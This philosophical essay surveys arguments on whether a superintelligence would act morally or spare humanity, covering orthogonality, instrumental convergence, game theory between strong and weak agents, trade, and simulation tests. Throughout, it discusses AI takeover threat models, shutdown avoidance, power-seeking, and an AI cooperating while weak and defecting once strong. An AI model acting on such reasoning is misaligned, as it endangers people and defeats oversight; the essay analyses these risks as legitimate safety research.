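The usual test case is the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice but has no inclination to do what the papers recommend. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists think the professor makes moral judgements and is unmoved by them. Internalists can agree that such a person could exist but deny that the professor's judgements are genuine. On their view, the professor may be using "wrong" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, roughly to mean "what people call wrong", or may not have fully grasped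 the concept. In either case the professor is no less intelligent. The judgements fall short because they lack the right connection to motives.

A superintelligence could declare killing to be wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without contradicting internalism. Internalism implies only that the machine did not make a sincere moral judgement, which Dung describes as "not comforting".

A superintelligence is supposed to surpass us in ethics as in everything else, so it may well know the moral truths in the sense that it can reliably say which acts are right and why. But internalism doesn't give it a motive if that is all "knowing" means. A defender of the argument could answer that a machine without the motive doesn't really know the moral truths, because knowing them includes being moved by them. The second premise then assumes that a superintelligence would have moral motives,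 which the argument was supposed to prove.

Weaker forms of internalism give the argument even less support. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and it might want to make paperclips far more than it wants to do right. Even the strong form implies only that the superintelligence would have some motive to do right, which might be too weak to determine how it acts.

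Practical rationality is the most promising of these conditions, since we might expect a superintelligence to be rational. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that skill at choosing means is only one part of rationality, and that a mind far beyond John von Neumann's would be unlikely to reason brilliantly about everything except what is worth wanting. On this view, it would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not. Bentham's Bulldog still gives the orthogonality thesis about even odds. The argument depends on a sense of "rational" that includes having worthwhile ends, and the dispute is over whether a superintelligence must be rational in that sense.

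A stronger claim is that understanding moral truth motivates any mind, whatever it wanted before. Häggström's version of the third premise is close to this, since he requires knowledge of morality to compel action. Dung's reply does not address this claim, which is about causes rather than what counts as a judgement. Clever psychopaths seem to be evidence against the claim. Bentham's Bulldog answers that they may not have followed the difficult argument for caring about others, and that humans, unlike a fully rational AI, are often too weak-willed to act on arguments they accept. That may be so, but this answer would explain away almost any human counterexample, which makes the claim very hard to test.

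### An agent that has to work out its own goals

So far, we have assumed that the superintelligence has a definite final goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins by noting that most goals are too complicated to write down in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left to clip. Engineers could answer some of these questions ahead of time but not all, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal is.

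An agent trying to learn a better version of its final goal seems to face what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If it judges the new version better by some standard, then that standard seems to be its real final goal. Without a standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means fitting beliefs, possible goals and means together with as little conflict as possible, and treating none of them as beyond revision. Coherence can guide the choice between versions of a goal, but it is too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think both that he has changed what he fundamentally cares about and that he has improved.

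Coherence does not make an agent good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Petersen therefore also appeals to identity. An agent that plans has to cooperate with its future selves, and things go badly when it can't. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman, Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will care about the pain when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Software can also copy itself and split, so a machine has no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that pursues the same goal.

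Petersen then extends the argument back to the machine's designers. The machine will see that they made it for a purpose of their own, much as it makes plans for its successors. It will ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers in turn took many of their goals from other people. If the boundaries between all these agents are blurred, the machine will look for a policy that fits everyone's goals together, and Petersen thinks this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

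The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from successors to predecessors. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because they will carry those goals out, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Petersen could answer that a machine with a half-specified goal has no settled goal to prefer, and that its designers' intentions are the best guide to the missing half. That might lead the machine to make useful paperclips, but it does not explain why the machine should give weight to strangers, whose wishes have little to do with what its designers meant by "paperclip".

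Petersen himself raises another objection. Engineers might be able to specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, and this simple goal might be enough for a superintelligence to start from. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. Four years later, in *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still listed how a system could learn its final values among the unsolved problems.

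### Learning from other minds

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that minds may become moral in the course of becoming intelligent. His model is human infants. They rely on their senses and on the adults around them before they have any proof that either is reliable, because they couldn't get proof any other way, and they become more selective later. To predict what adults will do, infants also have to learn what adults want and believe, which often differs from what the infants themselves want and believe.

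Toddlers in their second year will help a stranger finish a task without any reward. At three or four, children question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from someone in authority, and they give that as their reason. Railton suggests that there is a "root connection" between learning about the world and learning to respond to what matters ethically, so engineers could not remove the second ability without damaging the first. Language, for example, is useful only if enough people speak sincerely and helpfully. Another example comes from research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

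Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys, and calls the results only suggestive. Most would divert a trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists explain the difference by an aversion to using physical force. Yet between 60 and 70 percent of the students said that one should not beckon a man onto the track from a distance, which involves no force. They would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but mostly not for diverting the trolley. Railton infers that people judge acts partly by asking what kind of person would do them, using the same understanding of minds that they use for everything else.

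Dung objects that this concerns moral understanding, while the orthogonality thesis is about motives. A con artist must understand very well what the victim wants, but gives those wants no weight. Railton concedes that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and successful, but points out that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building one. The communities that work together best are the least Machiavellian.

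This is a good reply for minds that must learn alongside others of similar power, but a weaker one for an AI that can learn from what human cooperation has already produced, or that cooperates only with copies of itself. Railton thinks we should let AI systems "grow up socially", as our partners in learning, which implies that their upbringing matters as well as their intelligence. He does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral.

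### Feeling what others feel

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that cruelty and indifference come from ignorance. He thinks sociopaths know that their victims suffer but do not know what that suffering is like. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. Pearce argues that a mind with a perfected form of this ability would feel every pain it caused as its own, so it could not wantonly hurt anyone.

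Pearce regards selfishness as a delusion that the world centres on oneself, which persists because it helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. He thinks a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would be free of this delusion because it would understand experience from the inside as well as the formal workings of minds. He does not extend this to machines without consciousness, which he thinks could fill the world with bliss or agony without understanding what either meant.

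Gordon Worley, a reader of the essay, objected that humans feel empathy because they model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence might work differently. Another commenter replied that a mind without empathetic understanding would not be full-spectrum, but agreed that it could take over the world. This reply saves Pearce's claim by making empathy part of the definition of full-spectrum intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that the first superintelligence will be full-spectrum. Even a mind that felt our pain could end it by killing us painlessly.

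### Moral insight through reason

The philosopher Peter Singer began as an emotivist and then followed Hare, his teacher at Oxford. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must apply it to all similar cases. A slave owner who judged slavery right would have to accept being a slave if the positions were reversed. But Hare thought this requirement followed from the meaning of moral words, so the slave owner could avoid it by no longer using them. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), Singer explains that Hare's theory did not show why that would be irrational.

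Parfit's work helped persuade Singer that some moral truths are truths of reason, like those of mathematics. Singer takes his examples of such truths from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. One is that a person's good is no less important because it lies in the future. Another is that one individual's interests matter no more than the similar interests of another. Parfit avoided the word "realism" for this view because it suggests that moral truths are objects somewhere in the universe.

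These principles may feel self-evident only because evolution made us feel that way. Singer accepts this explanation for some moral feelings, such as disgust at incest, but not for impartiality, because caring equally about strangers would have been an evolutionary disadvantage. Yet thinkers in many cultures have arrived at something like impartiality. He suggests that we evolved the ability to reason because it was useful, and that reasoning then led us to impartiality, just as it led us from counting to higher mathematics. He admits he could be wrong.

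A reader commenting on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* notes that Euclid's parallel postulate seemed undeniable until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. An intelligent being that started from different moral axioms might likewise reach a consistent morality that most humans would find abhorrent. Thinkers in different cultures may agree on impartiality because large societies need rules that strangers can accept. If so, we could infer little from that agreement about minds that never had to live together.

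### What if morality does not favour humans?

Even if a superintelligence did what was right, humans might not survive. Häggström discusses a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, meaning that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure and least pain. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from this arrangement, so the superintelligence would convert us too.

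Bostrom suggested a compromise in which hedonium fills almost the whole accessible universe and the Milky Way is left for humans and other animals. Häggström points out that this is possible only if people can choose the superintelligence's values. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true and any superintelligence would act on it for that reason alone, nobody could make one leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals.

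Some philosophers accept this kind of outcome. Singer (2015), in *The Most Good You Can Do*, writes that the replacement of humans by other conscious, intelligent beings would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. He thinks AI's friendliness to us matters less than whether it promotes the wellbeing of all sentient beings. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to go on existing in their present form. Other moral theories would protect us, for example by giving each person a right not to be killed, so anyone who hopes that moral truth will keep humanity safe has to hope that one of these theories is correct.

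### Knowing, caring and finding out

Singer expects that rational aliens would understand why they should give our interests the same weight as their own similar interests. But he adds that some might understand the argument and eat us anyway, because they loved the taste. Dung thinks a superintelligence could also understand what is right without acting on it, because an agent judges a new goal by the one it already has, as Häggström also argued. Moral knowledge gives the agent a reason to change its goal only if it already cares about being moral.

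An AI could also care about doing right but be wrong about what is right. In a more recent essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives a perhaps 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The main difficulty is that nobody can check the answers. One reason for hope is that humans seem to have some philosophical knowledge, although evolution selected them only for reproduction. But careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, without correcting them if it started with the wrong ones. An AI that had never felt pain might also fail to see why pain is bad, though it could learn this judgement from human writing.

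Human writing may be a poor starting point for an AI learning what is right. If evolution shaped our moral beliefs for survival rather than truth, the AI could inherit our errors. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that such doubt makes it harder even to state what it means to align an AI with the right values.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to look for answers that nobody can check. In the first, philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever their conclusions. The best of these AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce, but the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled and never agree. The second comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many superintelligences to reason in different ways, find out which do best on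 questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask those the moral questions. But ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and success at forecasting might not show which AIs have them.

Both plans test an AI's answers, so an AI could pass without wanting to act on them. It might still be useful as an adviser if it reported its conclusions honestly.

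## Does a much stronger agent have reason to spare weaker ones?

An agent may know what is right and not be moved by it, but self-interest could still lead it to treat others well, as a shopkeeper can be polite to customers he doesn't care about. Whether a superintelligence would have similar reasons depends on what it wants and on what weaker agents can do for it or to it. Its final goals could be almost anything, but if instrumental convergence holds, we can predict some of the means it would seek.

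### Resources and rivals

Bostrom gives five examples of such means: survival, keeping the same goal over time, greater intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy. He thinks that for software, keeping the goal matters even more than survival, because an agent that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as the others keep working toward the same goal.

An agent with a modest goal might still have a use for vast resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again, because each check slightly reduces the chance of a mistake. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build computers and defences for that planet. Self-replicating probes would let it do this with little initial investment of resources, since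 it would need only one successful launch.

These agents never stop because they pursue every improvement, however small, and lose almost nothing by making the extra effort. An agent satisfied with a good enough result might leave most of the universe alone. But it might also build an agent that never stops to do its work, as Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He adds that if a company's AI went off into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

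The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that instrumental convergence holds under fairly broad conditions, and argues that the vast majority of goals favour plans in which the agent avoids shutdown. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or, if it stays on, in any of nine other states, and its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest. It will want to stay on nine times out of ten. Like the orthogonality thesis, this reasoning is about the range of possible goals and does not settle which goals training will produce.

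A superintelligence could have reason to remove people because they occupy land, use energy and, as Bostrom notes, "certainly constitute physical resources" themselves. People could also interfere with it. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second that might rival the first, so the first might find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that the superintelligence could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that these would use little energy compared with the person's body.

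### Reward and punishment

Fox and Shulman distinguish three ways intelligence might lead to good conduct. An agent might see that good conduct serves its interests, acquire a lasting disposition to behave well, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They consider each too weak or too unlikely to rely on.

Humans often benefit from behaving well because of how others react. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to write, mentions returned favours, a good reputation and the punishments that societies impose. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Fox argued that this incentive works only if others can monitor, punish and reward the agent, and that we may be unable to do so with a superintelligence.

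The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on power. As before, a player gets 3 points a round when both cooperate, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 when both defect. The threat to defect forever sustains cooperation between such players if another round is likely enough, and the same calculation works for patience. Suppose a point in the next round is worth δ points now. This number, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting when

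δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between the player's payoff in a round of successful cheating and in a round of punishment.

Now suppose one side is much stronger. It wins fights with few losses and keeps what it takes, so permanent conflict gives it 4 points a round, while peace still gives it 3. Cooperating is still worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, but defecting is now worth 5 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − δ for defecting, which is always more than 4. The strong side prefers the punishment to peace, so no discount factor makes cooperation worthwhile.

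Cooperation becomes harder to sustain well before that point. If the strong side gets 2 points a round from conflict, it needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to cooperate. At 2.5 points the minimum is 0.8, and at 3 points no amount of patience is enough.

The calculation also assumes that the weaker side will carry out its threat. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that wants zinc belonging to humans and can either buy it or steal it. The humans are strong enough to punish theft, but they will do so only if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft itself. The AI can therefore get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing.

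In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. He believed people follow rules of justice because the rules are useful to everyone, and we would gain nothing by following them with such creatures. He thought this was plainly our relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans in the same way, and had abandoned humanity as well as justice in their treatment of them. This example suggests that the strong can't be relied on to treat the weak gently when the weak have no way to enforce it.

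An AI might also cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi. He warns that if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its earlier good conduct would be little evidence of how it would act once strong, unless that conduct came from something other than self-interest.

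### Trade

Weak agents that cannot threaten anyone may still have something to trade. According to the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose an hour of human work produces either 1 design or 1 manufactured good, and an hour of machine work produces either 1,000 designs or 100 goods. The machine then gives up 10 designs for each good it makes, while the human gives up 1.

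If one good trades for 5 designs, both gain. In an hour, the human can make a good and trade it for 5 designs instead of producing 1 design. The machine gives 5 designs for a good it would have had to give up 10 designs to make, so each hour of human work saves it 5 designs, or only 18 seconds of its time.

In her essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes the claim sometimes made that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Ants could do a great deal for us, such as cleaning places we can't reach, keeping other insects off crops, or agreeing to stay out of our houses. We don't make these deals because we can't talk to ants, but people and AI systems can talk to each other.

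Grace is right that a much weaker party can still be useful. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response, Soares argues that this usefulness may not last. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. We keep cows partly because we do not yet know how to turn the same matter into something we would rather have. A sufficiently capable AI could take its trading partners apart and build better ones, or build machines that do the work without payment.

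Comparative advantage explains how two parties should divide their work, assuming both continue to exist. Yudkowsky points out that a horse's work is not always worth the hay it needs to live. In our example, the machine gains 5 designs from each hour of human work. If it could get more than that from the land and energy that support the human for an hour, and could take them at little loss to itself, it would do better to take them, unless something like property rights prevented it.

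This might not require a very efficient machine. A human body uses about 100 watts, which would run a 20-kilowatt machine for 18 seconds in every hour, just long enough to produce 5 designs. A machine that needed less than 20 kilowatts would gain more from using that energy itself than from the trade. The land that feeds the human gives the machine a further reason not to trade, because crops capture only a small part of the sunlight that falls on a field, and a machine could collect much more of it.

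### Taxing people instead of robbing them

A strong agent might also keep people alive so that it could tax them. Thompson considers an AI that cares nothing for humans, has no rivals and is too strong to punish. If it takes everything people have, they will produce less in future. Suppose it could either seize 5 units this year and only 1 in each later year, or tax people 3 units every year. These are the same payoffs as in the repeated game, so it will choose taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. If this argument is right, developers who make AIs short-sighted to stop them seeking power might make them more predatory.

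People would be better off with several rival AIs in different places, because they could move some of their production away from the greediest one. They would be worse off with an AI that had only one chance to take from them. Thompson argues that even then people would have some bargaining power, because an AI can't steal zinc that people haven't produced yet. If people made only enough for themselves, an AI that wanted more might pay them in advance.

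Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Survival could still be grim, since he accepts that his model also describes a slave owner who leaves the slaves just enough to remain productive.

The model assumes the AI earns less after robbing people than it would by taxing them. Suppose instead that it could put its own machines on their land and earn 4 units a year, compared with 3 from taxes. The condition for taxing them would then be δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2, which no agent can meet, and a more patient AI would have more reason to seize the land. Thompson answers that an AI would have better uses for its computing power than mundane work. This is the argument from comparative advantage again, and it fails once the AI can get more from people's land and energy than from their work.

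### Habits of kindness

People can keep behaving well after their reasons for it are gone, as when they tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Kant described a moral shift in which someone who behaves well for advantage comes to value doing so for its own sake. An AI that grew up among agents who rewarded kindness might change in a similar way. The essay *niceness is unnatural* describes this hope before arguing against it. The hope is that there may be only a few ways for a young mind to succeed among other agents with their own desires, and that a common one may be to make compassion and respect for those desires part of its core goals.

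One objection, in LessWrong's entry, is that a powerful agent would avoid such a shift to protect its present goals. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal if others could verify this and would not deal with it otherwise. A much stronger agent needs others' trust less, so it has less reason to make such a change.

This objection applies to an agent that already has settled goals and knows how to protect them. An AI's dispositions could form earlier, during training. If kindness became one of its final goals then, the AI would later protect it along with the others. But training that rewards kind behaviour could also produce an agent that is kind only because this serves its other goals, and we might not be able to tell the difference until kindness no longer served them.

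Cannon agrees with Fox that engineers should not count on benevolence to emerge by itself, but he questions Fox's picture of an agent with fixed goals. Humans and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust to circumstances, and he doubts that a mind too rigid to do this would count as superintelligent. An AI built to win at chess or make money might defeat its own purpose if it destroyed the society in which chess and money exist. But it could keep the parts of that society it needed, or build its own chess opponents, without sparing everyone else.

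Fox used horses to show that people treat animals well only as long as it serves them. Cannon replied by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. Campaigners protect animals because they care about them, not because horses gained the power to reward or punish us. Cannon's example therefore supports the hope that strong agents will value the weak for their own sake.

### A little care might be enough

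A superintelligence would not have to care very much, because sparing us would be cheap. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun. We can find the share of sunlight that it intercepts by dividing the area of its disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

π(6.4 × 10^6)^2 / 4π(1.5 × 10^11)^2 ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. Human bodies need far less. At 100 watts each, 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, which is about 1 part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

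Yudkowsky replies that nobody gives something up merely because it is a small part of what they have. When he wrote, the businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault will not send someone $77 just because they ask. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he would run out after about two billion of them, probably without buying any particular thing we had in mind. He would have to want that thing, and in the same way an AI will leave sunlight for Earth only if it has some reason to want Earth to have it.

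The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a much stronger agent might well have reason to spare weaker ones. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing us would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing us would be a delay of perhaps a month, because growing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Even a very slight preference for our survival could outweigh these losses. Most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many causes. Christiano's examples include protecting the environment and honouring gods that people are fairly sure do not exist.

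He also argues that minds tend to acquire their preferences in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, care at least a little about creatures that can do nothing for them. Competition would do little to remove such a preference, since acting on it takes almost no resources.

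The same reasoning applies to slight preferences against us. An AI might particularly want Earth as a site for a data centre, dislike humans, or be too impatient to accept any delay. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thinks the most likely cause of those deaths would be AIs fighting one another, because an AI that grew a few days faster might win a much larger share of everything. A fairly weak AI might also carry out threats to make people surrender.

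Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise predicts that a large fraction of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. These estimates are all rough. One commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered that estimate to about 20 percent.

### What would it care about?

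Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about us even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Yudkowsky argues that human kindness depended on accidents of our history, which AIs do not share. Our ancestors needed to exchange favours but were not clever enough to track them exactly, and they understood other people by using their own minds as models.

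Christiano replies that if many separate things made humans kinder, kindness looks less like a fluke, and other minds may have their own reasons to be kind. Training AIs on human writing and rewarding them for treating people well seems at least as likely to produce kindness as the pressures on our ancestors were. He concedes that if training often rewarded an AI for being unkind, it would eventually stop being kind. We have only one intelligent species to learn from, so we can't be nearly certain that AIs will lack kindness or very confident that they will have it.

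An AI that cared slightly about humans might also care about the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences would interact, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. People who love dogs have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. An AI might similarly keep human-like creatures that suited its tastes better than we do.

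Even an AI that wanted people to get what they want could interpret this in ways we would regret. For example, it might grant any wish within a small budget, and only the most careful people might survive their own wishes. Soares suggests that humans with enough power might treat nature similarly, preserving it but redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

Christiano answers that people usually try something else when the person they are helping hates the help. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that we don't want to die. This is a good answer if the AI cares about what we want, but not if, like the dog breeders, it cares about having creatures of a certain kind. Making such an AI care more might only make it more determined to improve us. During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep people alive and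 alter them, which he does not consider a good outcome. Christiano considers even a 10 percent chance of mass death unacceptable.

### Mothers and scientists

Developers could try to design AI to care about us. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that they give AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. A baby cannot threaten or pay its mother, but it can influence her by crying because she cares about it.

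Caring about weaker agents is the right kind of motive because it does not depend on their power or usefulness. It might also be stable. A loving mother would refuse a drug that would make her stop loving her child, and an AI that truly cared about us would have the same reason to keep that goal as any agent has to keep its own.

Hinton did not know how to build such an instinct. Evolution produced maternal care in animals over millions of years, along with other motives. *Godseed* (2014), which surveys goals that people might give an AI, warns that an AI modelled on the human mind would have all of our malevolence as well as our benevolence. Developers would therefore have to copy maternal care without copying other human motives. They would also have to change it, because mothers usually favour their own children over other people's, and an AI would have to care for everyone. Mothers also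 overrule their children, which is acceptable partly because the children will grow up, but people might remain weaker than the AI forever.

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity instead. When he launched the company xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would want to keep humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without. Curiosity would arise more easily than maternal love, since Bostrom expects almost any agent to value information as a means to its goals. But it is a poor substitute for care. According to *Godseed*, curiosity "has little to do with benevolence", and the pursuit of more information is rather ruthless.

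Musk's argument gives a curious AI a reason to study humans, but the AI could do that while treating us very badly. Scientists find mice interesting, and they breed, infect and dissect them. A curious AI might learn more from a famine than from a prosperous city. It might also need only a few of us, or lose interest once it had a detailed record of how we lived. Even if it never tired of humans, it could probably design creatures it found more interesting, and it would want the same matter and energy for telescopes and computers that a paperclip maximiser would want for paperclips.

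*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post, accepts that superintelligence could well cause human extinction, but argues that people might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. An AI that doubted its judgement and was reluctant to act alone would be less likely to remake people according to its own idea of what is good for them, so humility could make up for some of the defects of a maternal AI. Developers would have to build in that humility and make it last. An agent that is sure of its goal and strong enough to pursue it alone usually loses something by waiting for others to agree, so it has no reason to become humble by itself.

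## Could the thought of still stronger agents restrain a superintelligence?

A superintelligence with nothing to fear from humans might still fear a stronger agent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited the mathematician I. J. Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it. He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it, since its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate.

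The ordinary golden rule benefits equals who meet often, because each can return the other's treatment. Under Good's rule, those treated kindly are too weak to return the kindness, so any reward must come from stronger agents who did not receive it. A superintelligence may also know of no stronger agent. It could still benefit from following the rule if it is in a simulation that someone runs to test it, if it later meets a stronger civilisation that judges its record, or if its choice is evidence of how similar agents elsewhere treat those weaker than themselves.

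### A test in a simulation

A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate worlds in which a new AI seizes control, and watch what the AI does. If the simulators rewarded AIs that spared the people around them, any AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to spare people too. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

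Suppose mercy costs the AI an amount *c*. With probability *s*, there is a tester who will pay *G* if the AI is merciful. With probability *t*, there is a tester who wants the opposite and will pay *G* if it is not. Mercy then brings *sG* − *c* on average and ruthlessness brings *tG*, so mercy pays if

(*s* − *t*)*G* > *c*.

The argument is tempting because *c*, the share of the Sun's output that an AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight, is only 4.5 × 10^−10. If the reward were one thousandth of the Sun's output, *s* would have to exceed *t* by only about 1 in 2.2 million for sparing Earth to be worthwhile, and an AI could hardly be that sure that nobody was testing it.

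But the AI can't be sure of *t* either. If *s* is 1 in 1,000 and *t* is 1.001 in 1,000, mercy is the worse choice, and nobody can estimate such probabilities nearly that precisely. Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular. They might equally reward an AI for being good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Simulators who reward corkscrews make little difference, because a merciful AI can make them almost as well as a ruthless one. But simulators who reward efficiency add to *t*, because mercy is always slightly inefficient.

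Matolcsi answers that an AI should consider who would want to simulate this moment on Earth. The obvious candidates are Earth's own descendants, either humans whose AI served them well or AIs that had taken over. He thinks the humans would have at least as much reason to do it. An AI that had taken over might run such simulations out of curiosity about other AIs, without rewarding any of them for cruelty. This is a fair reason to think *s* is larger than *t*, but it relies on guesses about the motives of beings nobody has observed.

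The AI might also be able to tell that it is not in a simulation. Soares points out that reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and that an AI could check whether its world is real by solving problems that are very hard to solve but easy to verify. Matolcsi accepts that people today could not fool a superintelligence, but he thinks a civilisation spanning galaxies could fool a young AI that was only just clever enough to take over, if necessary by staging the test on real planets. The AI's mercy would then have to become permanent before the AI grew clever enough to see through such tests.

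Developers could instead try to train the belief into an AI. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes a worldview called "Simulation Theology". It draws an analogy with belief systems that reduce antisocial behaviour in psychopaths by persuading them that someone is always watching. A superintelligence could examine such a belief much more thoroughly than a person can, and might drop it after discovering that its developers had installed it as a means of control. The belief could also backfire, because an AI that thinks the people around it are simulated may conclude that hurting them does no real harm.

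### Meeting an older civilisation

Even an agent that is certain its world is real can't be sure it will remain the strongest agent there. If it spreads through space, it may meet a civilisation with a head start of millions of years. To hold the newcomer to account, that civilisation would have to find out how it had treated its makers, care, and be strong enough to act. The newcomer would have had plenty of time to destroy the evidence or forge a better record.

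An older civilisation might care because it is benevolent, or because the record shows how the newcomer behaves when nobody can punish it. That record would matter most to a civilisation of similar strength, which would need to know whether it could trust the newcomer. A civilisation that could punish the newcomer without risk would need to trust it less. The difficulty with *s* and *t* also applies here, since the older civilisation might itself be made up of machines that had killed their makers.

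Soares thinks the prospect of such a meeting might lead an AI to scan people's brains before killing them, in case someone later wanted to buy the scans. Kind aliens might then revive the people and give them somewhere to live. But the AI could earn this payment without leaving anyone alive on Earth.

### Choosing alongside similar agents

Following Good's rule might benefit an agent even if nobody tests or meets it. This depends on how an agent should choose when its choice is correlated with the choices of others. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome while holding fixed everything outside its control. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs that act, without holding those things fixed, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*.

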